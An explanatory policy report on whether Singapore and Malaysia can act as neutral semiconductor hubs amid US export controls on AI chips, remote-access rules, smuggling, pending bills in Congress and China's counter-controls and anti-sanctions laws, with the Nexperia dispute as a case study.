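More factories can relieve a shortage only if they make the chips that are scarce, and most fabs in Singapore make mature chips. Bruno Sergi, who teaches at Harvard Extension School, and Kevin Chen, an economist at the firm Horizon Financial, address this problem in *How Singapore can become the 'Switzerland of chips'*, published in The Business Times. Their article is an outside proposal, not government policy.

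They concede that neither Singapore nor Malaysia will replace Taiwan, South Korea or the United States in advanced manufacturing. They think this matters less than it used to, because progress now depends more on packaging, memory and power management than on smaller transistors. They say TSMC's advanced packaging has limited Nvidia's growth more than transistor density has, and cite a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaging plant that Micron began building in Singapore in January 2025. They also note that most buyers, such as carmakers, need only simple chips.

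Sergi and Chen compare this with Switzerland, which they say became indispensable in the twentieth century by connecting finance, trade and rival political blocs. They want Singapore to do three things:

1. Concentrate on advanced packaging, AI infrastructure and skilled workers, and stop trying to outspend the big chipmaking countries on subsidies.
2. Become the place where South-east Asia's data is stored and used to train AI models.
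3. Protect its neutrality, so that American and Chinese companies can both still invest and meet there.

Packaging and memory have largely been the scarce steps in making AI chips. But Epoch AI expects advanced processor wafers to become scarcer too, so leading-edge fabs remain important. Malaysia's long experience with ordinary packaging does not add to the advanced capacity Nvidia needs unless a company brings advanced packaging there.

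Becoming indispensable is harder still. Many countries make mature chips, so a customer could eventually replace a Singaporean supplier. Sergi and Chen's argument relies on Singapore combining chips, capital, talent and data in one place, but it has little land for the data centres this would require. Their suggestions range from sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, where data centres are already being built, to computers in orbit.

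### Jobs and skills

Malaysia has assembled and tested chips for decades, and Anwar wants it to move into better-paid work. His 2024 plan was to train 60,000 engineers and set up at least ten sizeable local companies in chip design and advanced packaging, along with about 100 smaller ones. He gave no deadline, but his investment minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, spoke of five to ten years, BenarNews reports.

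Fabs are an inefficient way to create jobs. NXP and Vanguard expect their plant to employ about 1,500 people, so it would take 40 such plants to employ 60,000. The Malaysian plan partly addresses this by emphasising design, which needs many engineers and no fab. Whether those engineers find work at home depends on local companies, and a government can't create successful businesses as reliably as it can train people.

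Supporters of neutral hubs can point to Singapore's history. It has hosted chip factories since 1968, and electronics makes up almost half of its manufacturing, which contributes about a fifth of the economy, according to Lim. That puts electronics at roughly a tenth of national output. But the industry took decades to build, and a country that starts now faces far more competition.

### Will buyers turn to Huawei if the United States refuses?

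The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the first US attempt to limit AI chips for third countries, put Switzerland in a second tier with Singapore, Malaysia and many others. The rule limited each second-tier country to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies. That is equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each.

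The association complained that India and Luxembourg had the same limit. It also warned that wafers and unpackaged chips could count against the limit each time they moved between factories, so countries with many foundries or packaging plants, Malaysia in particular, might have used up their allowances on chips that were only passing through.

American companies also made a broader argument against the rule. They argued that a customer planning data centres needs to know it can buy more chips later. If Washington might block those purchases, the customer looks for another supplier, most likely a Chinese one. Once its engineers have built their systems around Chinese chips and software, switching back is expensive. The United States then loses sales and influence over how other countries use AI.

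Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this case in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025). He called the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks. Nvidia said in January 2025 that the rule would "squander America's hard-won technological advantage". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told US lawmakers that "if we step back, others will step in", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*. Most AI developers use Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, which competes with Huawei's CANN.

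Trade associations took the same side. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". The Computer & Communications Industry Association had already joined four other associations in a protest letter in December 2024, according to CCIA (2025).

The companies were willing to keep some controls. Smith wanted to keep the rule's security standards for data centres and its restrictions on how customers use AI, but drop its limits on quantity. The Semiconductor Industry Association was less happy with the special approvals for large data-centre operators, which it said would concentrate the market in a few big cloud companies, of which Microsoft is one of the largest.

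The argument succeeded in May 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned the rule after complaints from the industry and foreign governments, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. It failed in November 2026, although Nvidia had lobbied against the new rule and said that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

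The argument is weakest on supply, because buyers can turn to Huawei only if it has enough chips to sell them. Nvidia told the Trump administration in 2025 that Huawei could meet global demand with its stockpile and its manufacturing partner's growing capacity, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). Nvidia was arguing for sales to China, but its case for selling to third countries rests on the same fear of Huawei. Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped design the controls, estimated that even 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2025 would have had only 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year.

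Nvidia's spokesperson replied that leading Chinese AI models already run well on Chinese hardware. That suggests the chips are usable, but gives little indication of how many China can spare for export. Smith's comparison with 5G is a better reply because a country that chooses a supplier today may keep it for a decade, and Chinese production could grow a great deal in that time.

The November rule also exempts companies with US headquarters from the new licences if they report their shipments, so a Malaysian bank can still rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud provider. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that such customers would be less affected than telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. The industry's warning is most plausible for these would-be owners, some of whom want their own chips to avoid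 depending on an American provider.

The claim about lost revenue looks weak for now. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. But NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected performance to remain strong, with "demand far exceeding supply". With demand that high, Nvidia can find other buyers for chips it cannot sell to Malaysian companies.

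Some supporters of controls go further. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* that during a shortage, every advanced chip sold abroad is one that Americans cannot use. Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world (Tom's Hardware, 2025). That seems inconsistent with Kress's account of demand, unless Nvidia always serves American customers first. The revenue argument would be much stronger if the shortage ended and Nvidia had chips left over.

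### What evidence can settle

Evidence could confirm or refute much of the case for neutral hubs:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Neutrality attracts factories | Whether companies choose neutral countries over similar sites in allied ones |
| More sites make supply safer | Whether a new factory can replace the output of an existing one |
| More capacity eases the AI chip shortage | Whether the hubs add accelerators, HBM or advanced packaging |
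| US limits push buyers to China | Whether buyers who cannot get American chips order Chinese ones |
| US limits cost American companies money | Whether those companies have chips they cannot sell elsewhere |

Other disagreements are about values. People can agree on the risk of a blockade and still disagree about how much extra to pay for a second source. The European Commission objected that the AI Diffusion Rule would give EU countries "second-tier status". A government could reasonably resent that status even if it never expected to reach its limit on chip imports.

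Nvidia says that national security comes first when it conflicts with commercial opportunity. Its critics in Washington agree, so the two sides mostly dispute facts, such as how many chips Huawei can make. Anwar's disagreement with Washington is more about priorities. He has told US diplomats that geopolitics is not a zero-sum game, and he calls China an important ally. Better data on smuggling or Huawei's output would not settle how far Malaysia should go in enforcing another country's security policy.

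## The case that neutral hubs let China escape the controls

Many members of the US Congress think neutral hubs give China a way around the controls. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in "places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

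Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak occurred far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US Justice Department is investigating.

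Advocates of tighter controls argue that AI compute has military and strategic value, and that limiting China's supply does little good if a third country offers Chinese companies the same chips, tools or rented computing. They add that a hub that earns money from both sides has little reason to check its customers. They conclude that a country's access to American chips should depend on its verified conduct or on its alignment with the United States.

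### Military use and the AI race

Some advocates worry mainly about China's armed forces. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that AI chips concern "the future of military warfare" (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, and says some chips reached military research institutions (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

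Others want to preserve the American lead in AI as a whole. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), Republican Senator Pete Ricketts attributes that lead largely to "our dominance of global compute power".

These two aims call for different policies. Keeping chips from the Chinese military mostly requires screening military buyers and their suppliers. Preserving a general lead requires limiting what any large Chinese company can use, even one that only makes a shopping assistant. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is closer to the second policy. It covers companies headquartered in China, whether or not they work for the military, and aims to hinder them from training advanced models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest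 products to shoppers, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

Supporters of the broad approach can answer that the military could later adopt a model that a civilian company trained. That is plausible, but the same argument would justify restricting almost any powerful general-purpose model, so the case for the rule depends heavily on how valuable a lead in AI is.

### Why limits on China extend to its neighbours

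Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need visible buildings and a lot of electricity. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls rest on untested assumptions. They assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing, but they provide no way to do any of these things.

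Renting computing power is especially hard to police because no chip crosses a border. When a Chinese developer logs in to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, customs officers have nothing to inspect.

As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. It links these imports to data centres that sold computing to Chinese companies, a practice that appeared to be legal at the time. The timing supports the security argument but doesn't show how much of the new capacity served China. South-east Asia has its own demand for data centres, and many chips billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

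A limit can still work when a third country offers a substitute. Smuggling can be expensive and slow, and a buyer of smuggled servers may struggle to get repairs. The important measure is how much compute gets through, compared with what China can make or buy legally. By that measure, renting is probably a more serious gap than smuggling, because the customer gets a large working system that somebody else maintains.

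### A weak motive to check customers

Suppose a customer that may have Chinese owners wants to rent 1,000 accelerators from a Malaysian data centre. The operator earns the rent and Malaysia gains investment, but any harm to security falls mainly on the United States. Investigating the customer costs money and may end the deal. The operator and the Malaysian government therefore both do better by asking few questions, unless someone penalises them for it.

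The same reasoning applies to American companies. After Nvidia's general counsel testified to Congress in December, Mast said the company had probably run its checks like a maker of video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The weak motive to run checks therefore comes more from profit than from neutrality. But neutrality does make enforcement harder, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

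BIS is trying to change that motive. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. If hubs believe the threat, they will have good reason to check their customers, which would weaken this part of the case against them.

### Four remedies

Requiring licences by country lets BIS examine a sale before the chips leave, as it now does for many buyers in Singapore and Malaysia. This helps against buyers whose plans do not make sense, such as a new company with no data centre. But a dishonest buyer can lie on the application, and the licence does not show where the chips go afterwards. Smugglers can also move to a country without the requirement, although BIS can add countries to the list.

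**Limits on who may rent computing** address a gap left by shipping licences. They depend on data centres knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers. Ansari thinks such checks will be feasible soon, but warns that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several.

Software can help detect AI training from power use and network traffic. It has done so with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Detecting AI training also doesn't show whether a customer is training a shopping recommender, which the November rule exempts, or a chatbot.

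BIS may also lack the legal power to impose all of these limits. It had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a new law, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server in Singapore sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A round trip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The check can therefore rule out China, though it can't tell whether the chip is in Singapore or Johor.

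Nvidia and other companies once called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its own tracking software. This makes the technical objection less convincing.

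Tracking chips works against smuggling but doesn't prevent renting, since a chip in Johor can serve a customer in Shanghai without being moved. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip could record how much computing the chip does. Ansari cites estimates that developing such a meter would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take another four years.

The United States can also exempt buyers it trusts. The November rule exempts preapproved companies in the United Arab Emirates, where the United States can judge each company by its conduct. In Singapore and Malaysia, only companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Singaporean cloud company with a perfect record still needs a licence, even though Singapore has joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains.

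This exemption depends more on nationality than on verified conduct. A policy based on conduct would offer the Singaporean company a similar exemption if it passed the same audits. The separate limit on renting has no such exemption, so it applies to American companies' overseas data centres too.

### The bills before Congress

Five bills cover most of this agenda. Eastland's sources say the first three in the table are in the final text of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

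| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, let Congress stop some licences, and limit Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes |
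| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking tools for China, then extend US controls to their companies | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power to require licences for remote access | Passed by the House, not yet law |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information | Passed by the Senate and sent to the House |

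The Chip Security Act is the bill most relevant to smuggling through the hubs. It would require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Match Act mainly concerns toolmakers in countries such as Japan and the Netherlands.

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). It had no comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The Senate's version included all three bills. On 3 December, Scott became the last of the lawmakers whose approval the bills needed to enter the final text.

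Both chambers still have to pass that text and President Trump has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chances are good. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. This time the White House has contributed wording on overseas data centres, but as of mid-November Trump had not endorsed the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

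Mast compares the AI Overwatch Act with the rules for foreign arms sales. Under the House bill as introduced, Congress would get 30 days' notice of certain licences and could block one with a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate failed to override him. The fixed ban on Blackwell-class chips would therefore constrain a president more than Congress's power to review licences.

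### Objections and replies

Critics consider it inconsistent to restrict China's neighbours while selling chips to China. National Law Review calculates that under the November rule, a foreign data centre needs a licence once it gives Chinese companies access to 758 Nvidia H200s. Washington has approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, which would be nearly 1,200 times that threshold if all were as powerful as the H200.

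The administration can reply that it knows who receives a licensed chip and can attach conditions. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security caps shipments of each product to China at half the amount sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen remote users. The H200 is also a generation behind Blackwell. These facts help justify treating a licensed H200 differently from a smuggled Blackwell chip. They are a weaker reason to worry about a Chinese company renting H200s in Malaysia, where the operator could screen users too.

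Many hawks in Congress agree that the policy is inconsistent and would fix it by restricting both. Mast publicly opposed the H200 sales. The AI Overwatch Act would not fully resolve the inconsistency, because its fixed ban covers Blackwell-class chips but not the weaker H200. Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but that was a business decision it could reverse.

The restrictions also affect buyers who have done nothing wrong. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale expect companies to pay more to check for Chinese ownership, and warn that legitimate Singaporean firms may come under suspicion. They quote Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, who sums up the American message as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". The rule is less absolute, since BIS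 will consider licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

But if a data centre can't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A seller with plenty of other buyers may drop a small operator. Companies also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Supporters of the rule can point out that an honest company may still rent from an American cloud provider or apply for a licence.

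How well that second option works depends on BIS. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS analysis, that the Commerce Department emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. BIS now has to consider applications from five more countries, and data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A long delay can hurt an honest buyer as much as a refusal, but it doesn't affect smugglers, because they don't apply for licences.

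Congress could pay for more staff, and the exemption for American companies reduces the number of applications. But Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that the Commerce Department had silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. If those reports are right, the agency might have failed to act even with more staff.

Hub governments can also object that Washington is punishing them for other people's crimes. US prosecutors can charge individual smugglers, and in November 2025 they indicted three Chinese nationals accused of sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. But BIS justifies the country licences by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which does not require the government to be at fault. Prosecutors usually act after the chips have gone, so there is a case for checking shipments in advance. That case would be much stronger if a country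 could get off the list by showing that its own checks work.

Huang's main argument, which applies whether or not the hubs follow the rules, is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks. Closing the hubs to Chinese customers would protect that market further, because developers who could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have more reason to buy Huawei's.

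## China's case for self-reliance and against the controls

Investors' reaction to the November 2026 rule was broadly consistent with Huang's argument. The day after its release, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while shares in the Chinese foundry SMIC rose by as much as 9%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors were betting that Chinese companies would buy more Chinese-made chips.

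The restrictions strengthen the case for self-reliance. In November President Trump said he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips. Asked whether China was negotiating to buy them, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred reporters to China's existing position on the controls, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. A Chinese developer that relies on American chips can expect less advanced ones at best and may lose access to those too, so it may prefer a slower Chinese chip that Washington can't block.

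But China can't yet make all the advanced chips its AI companies want. Its government therefore objects to the controls while trying to make them irrelevant.

### What the government objects to

On 17 November 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry said the new rule undermined the international trade order, and it threatened countermeasures, according to the state-owned Global Times (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Guo called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the application of US law to conduct abroad.

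Chinese officials say the real aim of the controls is to hold back China's technology industry. The controls also apply to non-military companies, which gives this claim some support, although armed forces could also adopt civilian AI models.

The claim that the controls break trade rules is harder to assess. The ministry cited no treaty in its November statement. China challenged the first chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation was the wrong place to judge national security matters.

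The Chinese government also appeals to third countries' interests. In May 2025 the ministry said that American limits on Chinese chips deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI (China Daily, 2025). This argument may persuade a Malaysian company that now needs a US licence for Nvidia chips, although China would also gain if the company bought from Huawei instead.

### Why Chinese companies go to South-east Asia

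Chinese AI companies rent computing abroad because they can't get enough advanced chips at home. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. It expected smuggling to supply another 7%, The Business Times reports. The forecast supports the view that renting is a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling.

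Other companies move for more ordinary reasons. Xue Gong, a China specialist at the Singaporean research school RSIS, writes that many Chinese technology firms have expanded in South-east Asia to reduce their exposure to political risk elsewhere. They also need foreign customers, and she calls expansion abroad critical to their commercial survival.

In December 2025, the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The following month, China's commerce ministry said the sale needed to be investigated for a possible breach of export control law. A Chinese founder who moves to Singapore to reach American customers may therefore still need the Chinese government's permission to sell the company.

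### Controls on materials

In 2020 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, part of China's legislature, passed the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. It requires exporters to get a licence for listed goods, and foreign buyers to promise not to change how they use the goods or pass them on without permission. The law also allows China to penalise people outside the country and take countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls.

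The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) sets out the procedure for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses:

1. The Chinese supplier applies for a licence and submits proof of who will use the goods and for what.
2. The commerce ministry normally has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide. Expert reviews and site visits don't count towards that time.
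3. If the buyer doesn't cooperate with checks, the ministry can put it on a watchlist, which removes the deadline for later applications.
4. If the buyer breaks its promises, or may endanger China's security or interests, the ministry can put it on a control list and prohibit sales to it.

Article 49 of the regulation lets the ministry apply these rules to goods that foreign companies make outside China with Chinese materials or technology. This is China's counterpart to the US foreign direct product rule. In October 2025, the ministry (MOFCOM) used this power to control goods containing certain rare earths, a group of metals that China dominates.

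MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covered some magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, the materials a fab's machines use to coat wafers with thin films. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export one of these items if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For a $2,000 motor with such magnets, that threshold is $2, compared with $500 under the usual US threshold of 25%.

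The ministry planned to judge applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, so leading-edge fabs faced more scrutiny than mature ones. An anonymous source quoted by the newsletter Geopolitechs said the toolmaker ASML lobbied for alternatives because its machines contain rare earths.

China suspended the October controls in November 2025 as part of its trade truce with the United States. It has since extended that suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. China has also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. It announced the latest extension of the ban's suspension on 24 November, a week after threatening to retaliate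 for the new chip rule.

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 | Possible effect on a fab in Singapore or Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force | Delays or refusals for materials from China |
| Licences for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Delays or refusals for materials and machine parts from other countries too |
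| General licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | In force | Delays or refusals for materials from China |
| Ban on exporting those three materials to the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 | Little direct effect, but American suppliers could run short |
| Ban on exports to US military users | In force | Trouble getting materials for chips meant for American defence companies |

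### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

Article 12 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids any organisation or individual to implement, or help implement, another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company that loses money because of a violation can sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze a foreign company's assets in China and ban others in the country from dealing with it.

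In May 2025 the United States warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export controls. It later removed a reference to using them "anywhere in the world" (Fortune, 2025). China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May that anyone who helped enforce the American restrictions risked breaking Chinese law (Wang, 2025).

Suppose a Malaysian data centre had ordered Ascend chips and cancelled because of the American warning. Huawei might argue that the cancellation helped implement a US measure. Keeping the order, however, might have broken US rules. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* points out that China's law doesn't define what counts as helping to implement a foreign measure and has no waiver system.

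As of May 2025, Geopolitechs knew of only one public court case under Article 12. A European company had refused to pay a Chinese supplier nearly 100 million yuan because the supplier was under US sanctions. The supplier sued, and the European company paid after the US government granted it a licence to do so.

China expanded these laws in April 2026 with two State Council decrees:

- **Decree 834** allows the government to investigate threats to China's supply chains and restrict the trade or investment of foreign companies it holds responsible. A company that ends a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could face such an investigation, according to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction*.
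- **Decree 835** allows the justice ministry to declare a foreign measure improper and forbid people to comply with it. The government can put foreign companies that help implement the measure on a "Malicious Entity List". Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* notes that penalties can extend to any company that a listed one actually controls, with no fixed ownership threshold.

China soon began using such powers. In May 2026 the commerce ministry forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries, relying on rules from 2021. The justice ministry then used Decree 835 against a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the refinery order binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries. The Nuctech decision arguably applies outside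 China, but it is unclear what it requires of foreign companies there.

Neither decision concerned chips. A Chinese judgment would pose little risk to a Singapore fab with no assets, customers or suppliers in China, but few large chipmakers are in that position.

Even checking who owns a customer can bring US and Chinese rules into conflict. The November US rule requires foreign chip manufacturers and data centres to find out whether Chinese state-owned enterprises own or control their customers, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Decree 834 restricts collecting supply-chain information inside China if doing so breaks other Chinese laws. Ordinary checks remain legal, but a company may not know in advance which questions will cause trouble.

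### A Singapore fab with a Chinese supplier and a listed customer

A hypothetical fab in Singapore makes 28-nanometre chips with American machines, buys yttrium sputtering targets from China and sells chips to a Chinese appliance maker. The United States then puts the appliance maker on its Entity List, on terms as strict as Huawei's.

1. **The fab needs a US licence to keep supplying its customer.** If it ships without one, it risks US penalties and the loss of American machines and spare parts.
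2. **The fab stops shipping.** The customer can sue in China, claiming that the fab is implementing a discriminatory US measure. The Chinese government can also open a supply-chain investigation.
3. **The fab's materials come under threat.** Yttrium is one of the seven rare earths that China has controlled since April 2025. The commerce ministry could delay the supplier's next licence or put the fab on its control list.
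4. **The fab looks for another supplier.** It can currently buy targets from Japan, even if they contain Chinese yttrium. If the October 2025 controls return, the Japanese supplier may need a Chinese licence too, and China would in principle refuse one for a buyer on its control list.

A US licence to supply the appliance maker would remove the conflict, but the fab can't count on getting one. It could stock up on targets or find a supplier that uses no Chinese yttrium, but both options cost money and neither protects any business it has in China.

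China would have reasons to stop short of a ban. Gong writes that China has rarely used its export controls bluntly against South-east Asia, because its own companies depend on the region's supply chains. She thinks it could instead use licensing delays or informal guidance to discourage governments from moving too close to the United States. A fab would find it hard to tell whether a licence was delayed for political reasons.

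### Nexperia: one company, two supply chains

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, mature chips for cars and electronics. Wingtech had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, and the affiliates rule that BIS published in September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

The Dutch government intervened that same month to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. Jacobs reports in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* that China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October 2025, causing shortages for carmakers.

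The ban had such a large effect because about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The company's European fabs could still make wafers, but it had too little capacity outside Dongguan to turn them into finished chips.

China eased the ban in early November 2025, and the Dutch government suspended its own order. Supply did not fully recover, because Nexperia's European headquarters and its Chinese unit had stopped working together. The headquarters stopped sending wafers to China, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. By March 2026 the Chinese unit said it was making its own chips, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). In May Nexperia expected deliveries to return to normal gradually over the rest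 of the year.

The dispute is still in the courts. In May 2026 Wingtech used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to sue Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion. In November Nexperia began a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech and three others, accusing them of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech denies the allegations.

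Malaysia could benefit from the split. Nexperia planned to spend $300 million expanding a plant there and wanted to source 90% of its production outside China by mid-2026. Nexperia's Chinese unit demanded that the company stop replacing Chinese capacity.

The Nexperia dispute only partly shows what might happen to a hub. China acted after the Dutch government intervened in a Chinese-owned company, which was more provocative than a Singaporean fab obeying a US licence rule would be. The dispute is better evidence of how quickly a government can interrupt supply and how long a divided company takes to recover.

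### Do China's own controls weaken its case?

China's own export controls weaken its defence of free trade. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) found that China's October 2025 controls resembled US ones but covered many commercial goods regardless of their relevance to national security. China's objection to US control of chips made in Malaysia is hard to reconcile with its own control of magnets made in Japan.

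China's commerce ministry defended its controls on rare earths in October 2025, saying that the materials have military uses and that controlling them is common international practice, according to SMM (2025). It also said the controls were limited in scope and that it would make licensing easier for legitimate trade. Chinese officials describe other measures as a response to American pressure. In August 2026 the ministry called a new set of countermeasures against the United States "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

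These replies lead to different conclusions. If controls on foreign-made goods are normal security practice, China can object to how far the US rules go but not to their principle. If China's own controls are retaliation, it can still oppose the principle, but its controls are mainly a bargaining tool. China's willingness to suspend them during trade talks fits the second explanation better, although the United States suspended its affiliates rule in the same bargain.

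These controls may also hurt China in South-east Asia. Gong argues that they make it harder for Chinese companies to work with local partners, and that governments there may become more cautious about Chinese technology if they think Beijing could restrict it without clear rules.

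## Whether the dispute, AI demand or subsidies bring the factories

Chipmakers have continued to build in Singapore despite pressure from the US and China. On 28 September 2026 VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (VSMC), a joint company of Vanguard and NXP, opened the fab that the two had announced there in 2024. Customers had already booked all its planned output. The dispute may have sent business to Singapore, but the fab doesn't prove it, because the AI boom has filled fabs in many countries and Singapore also offers companies money to come.

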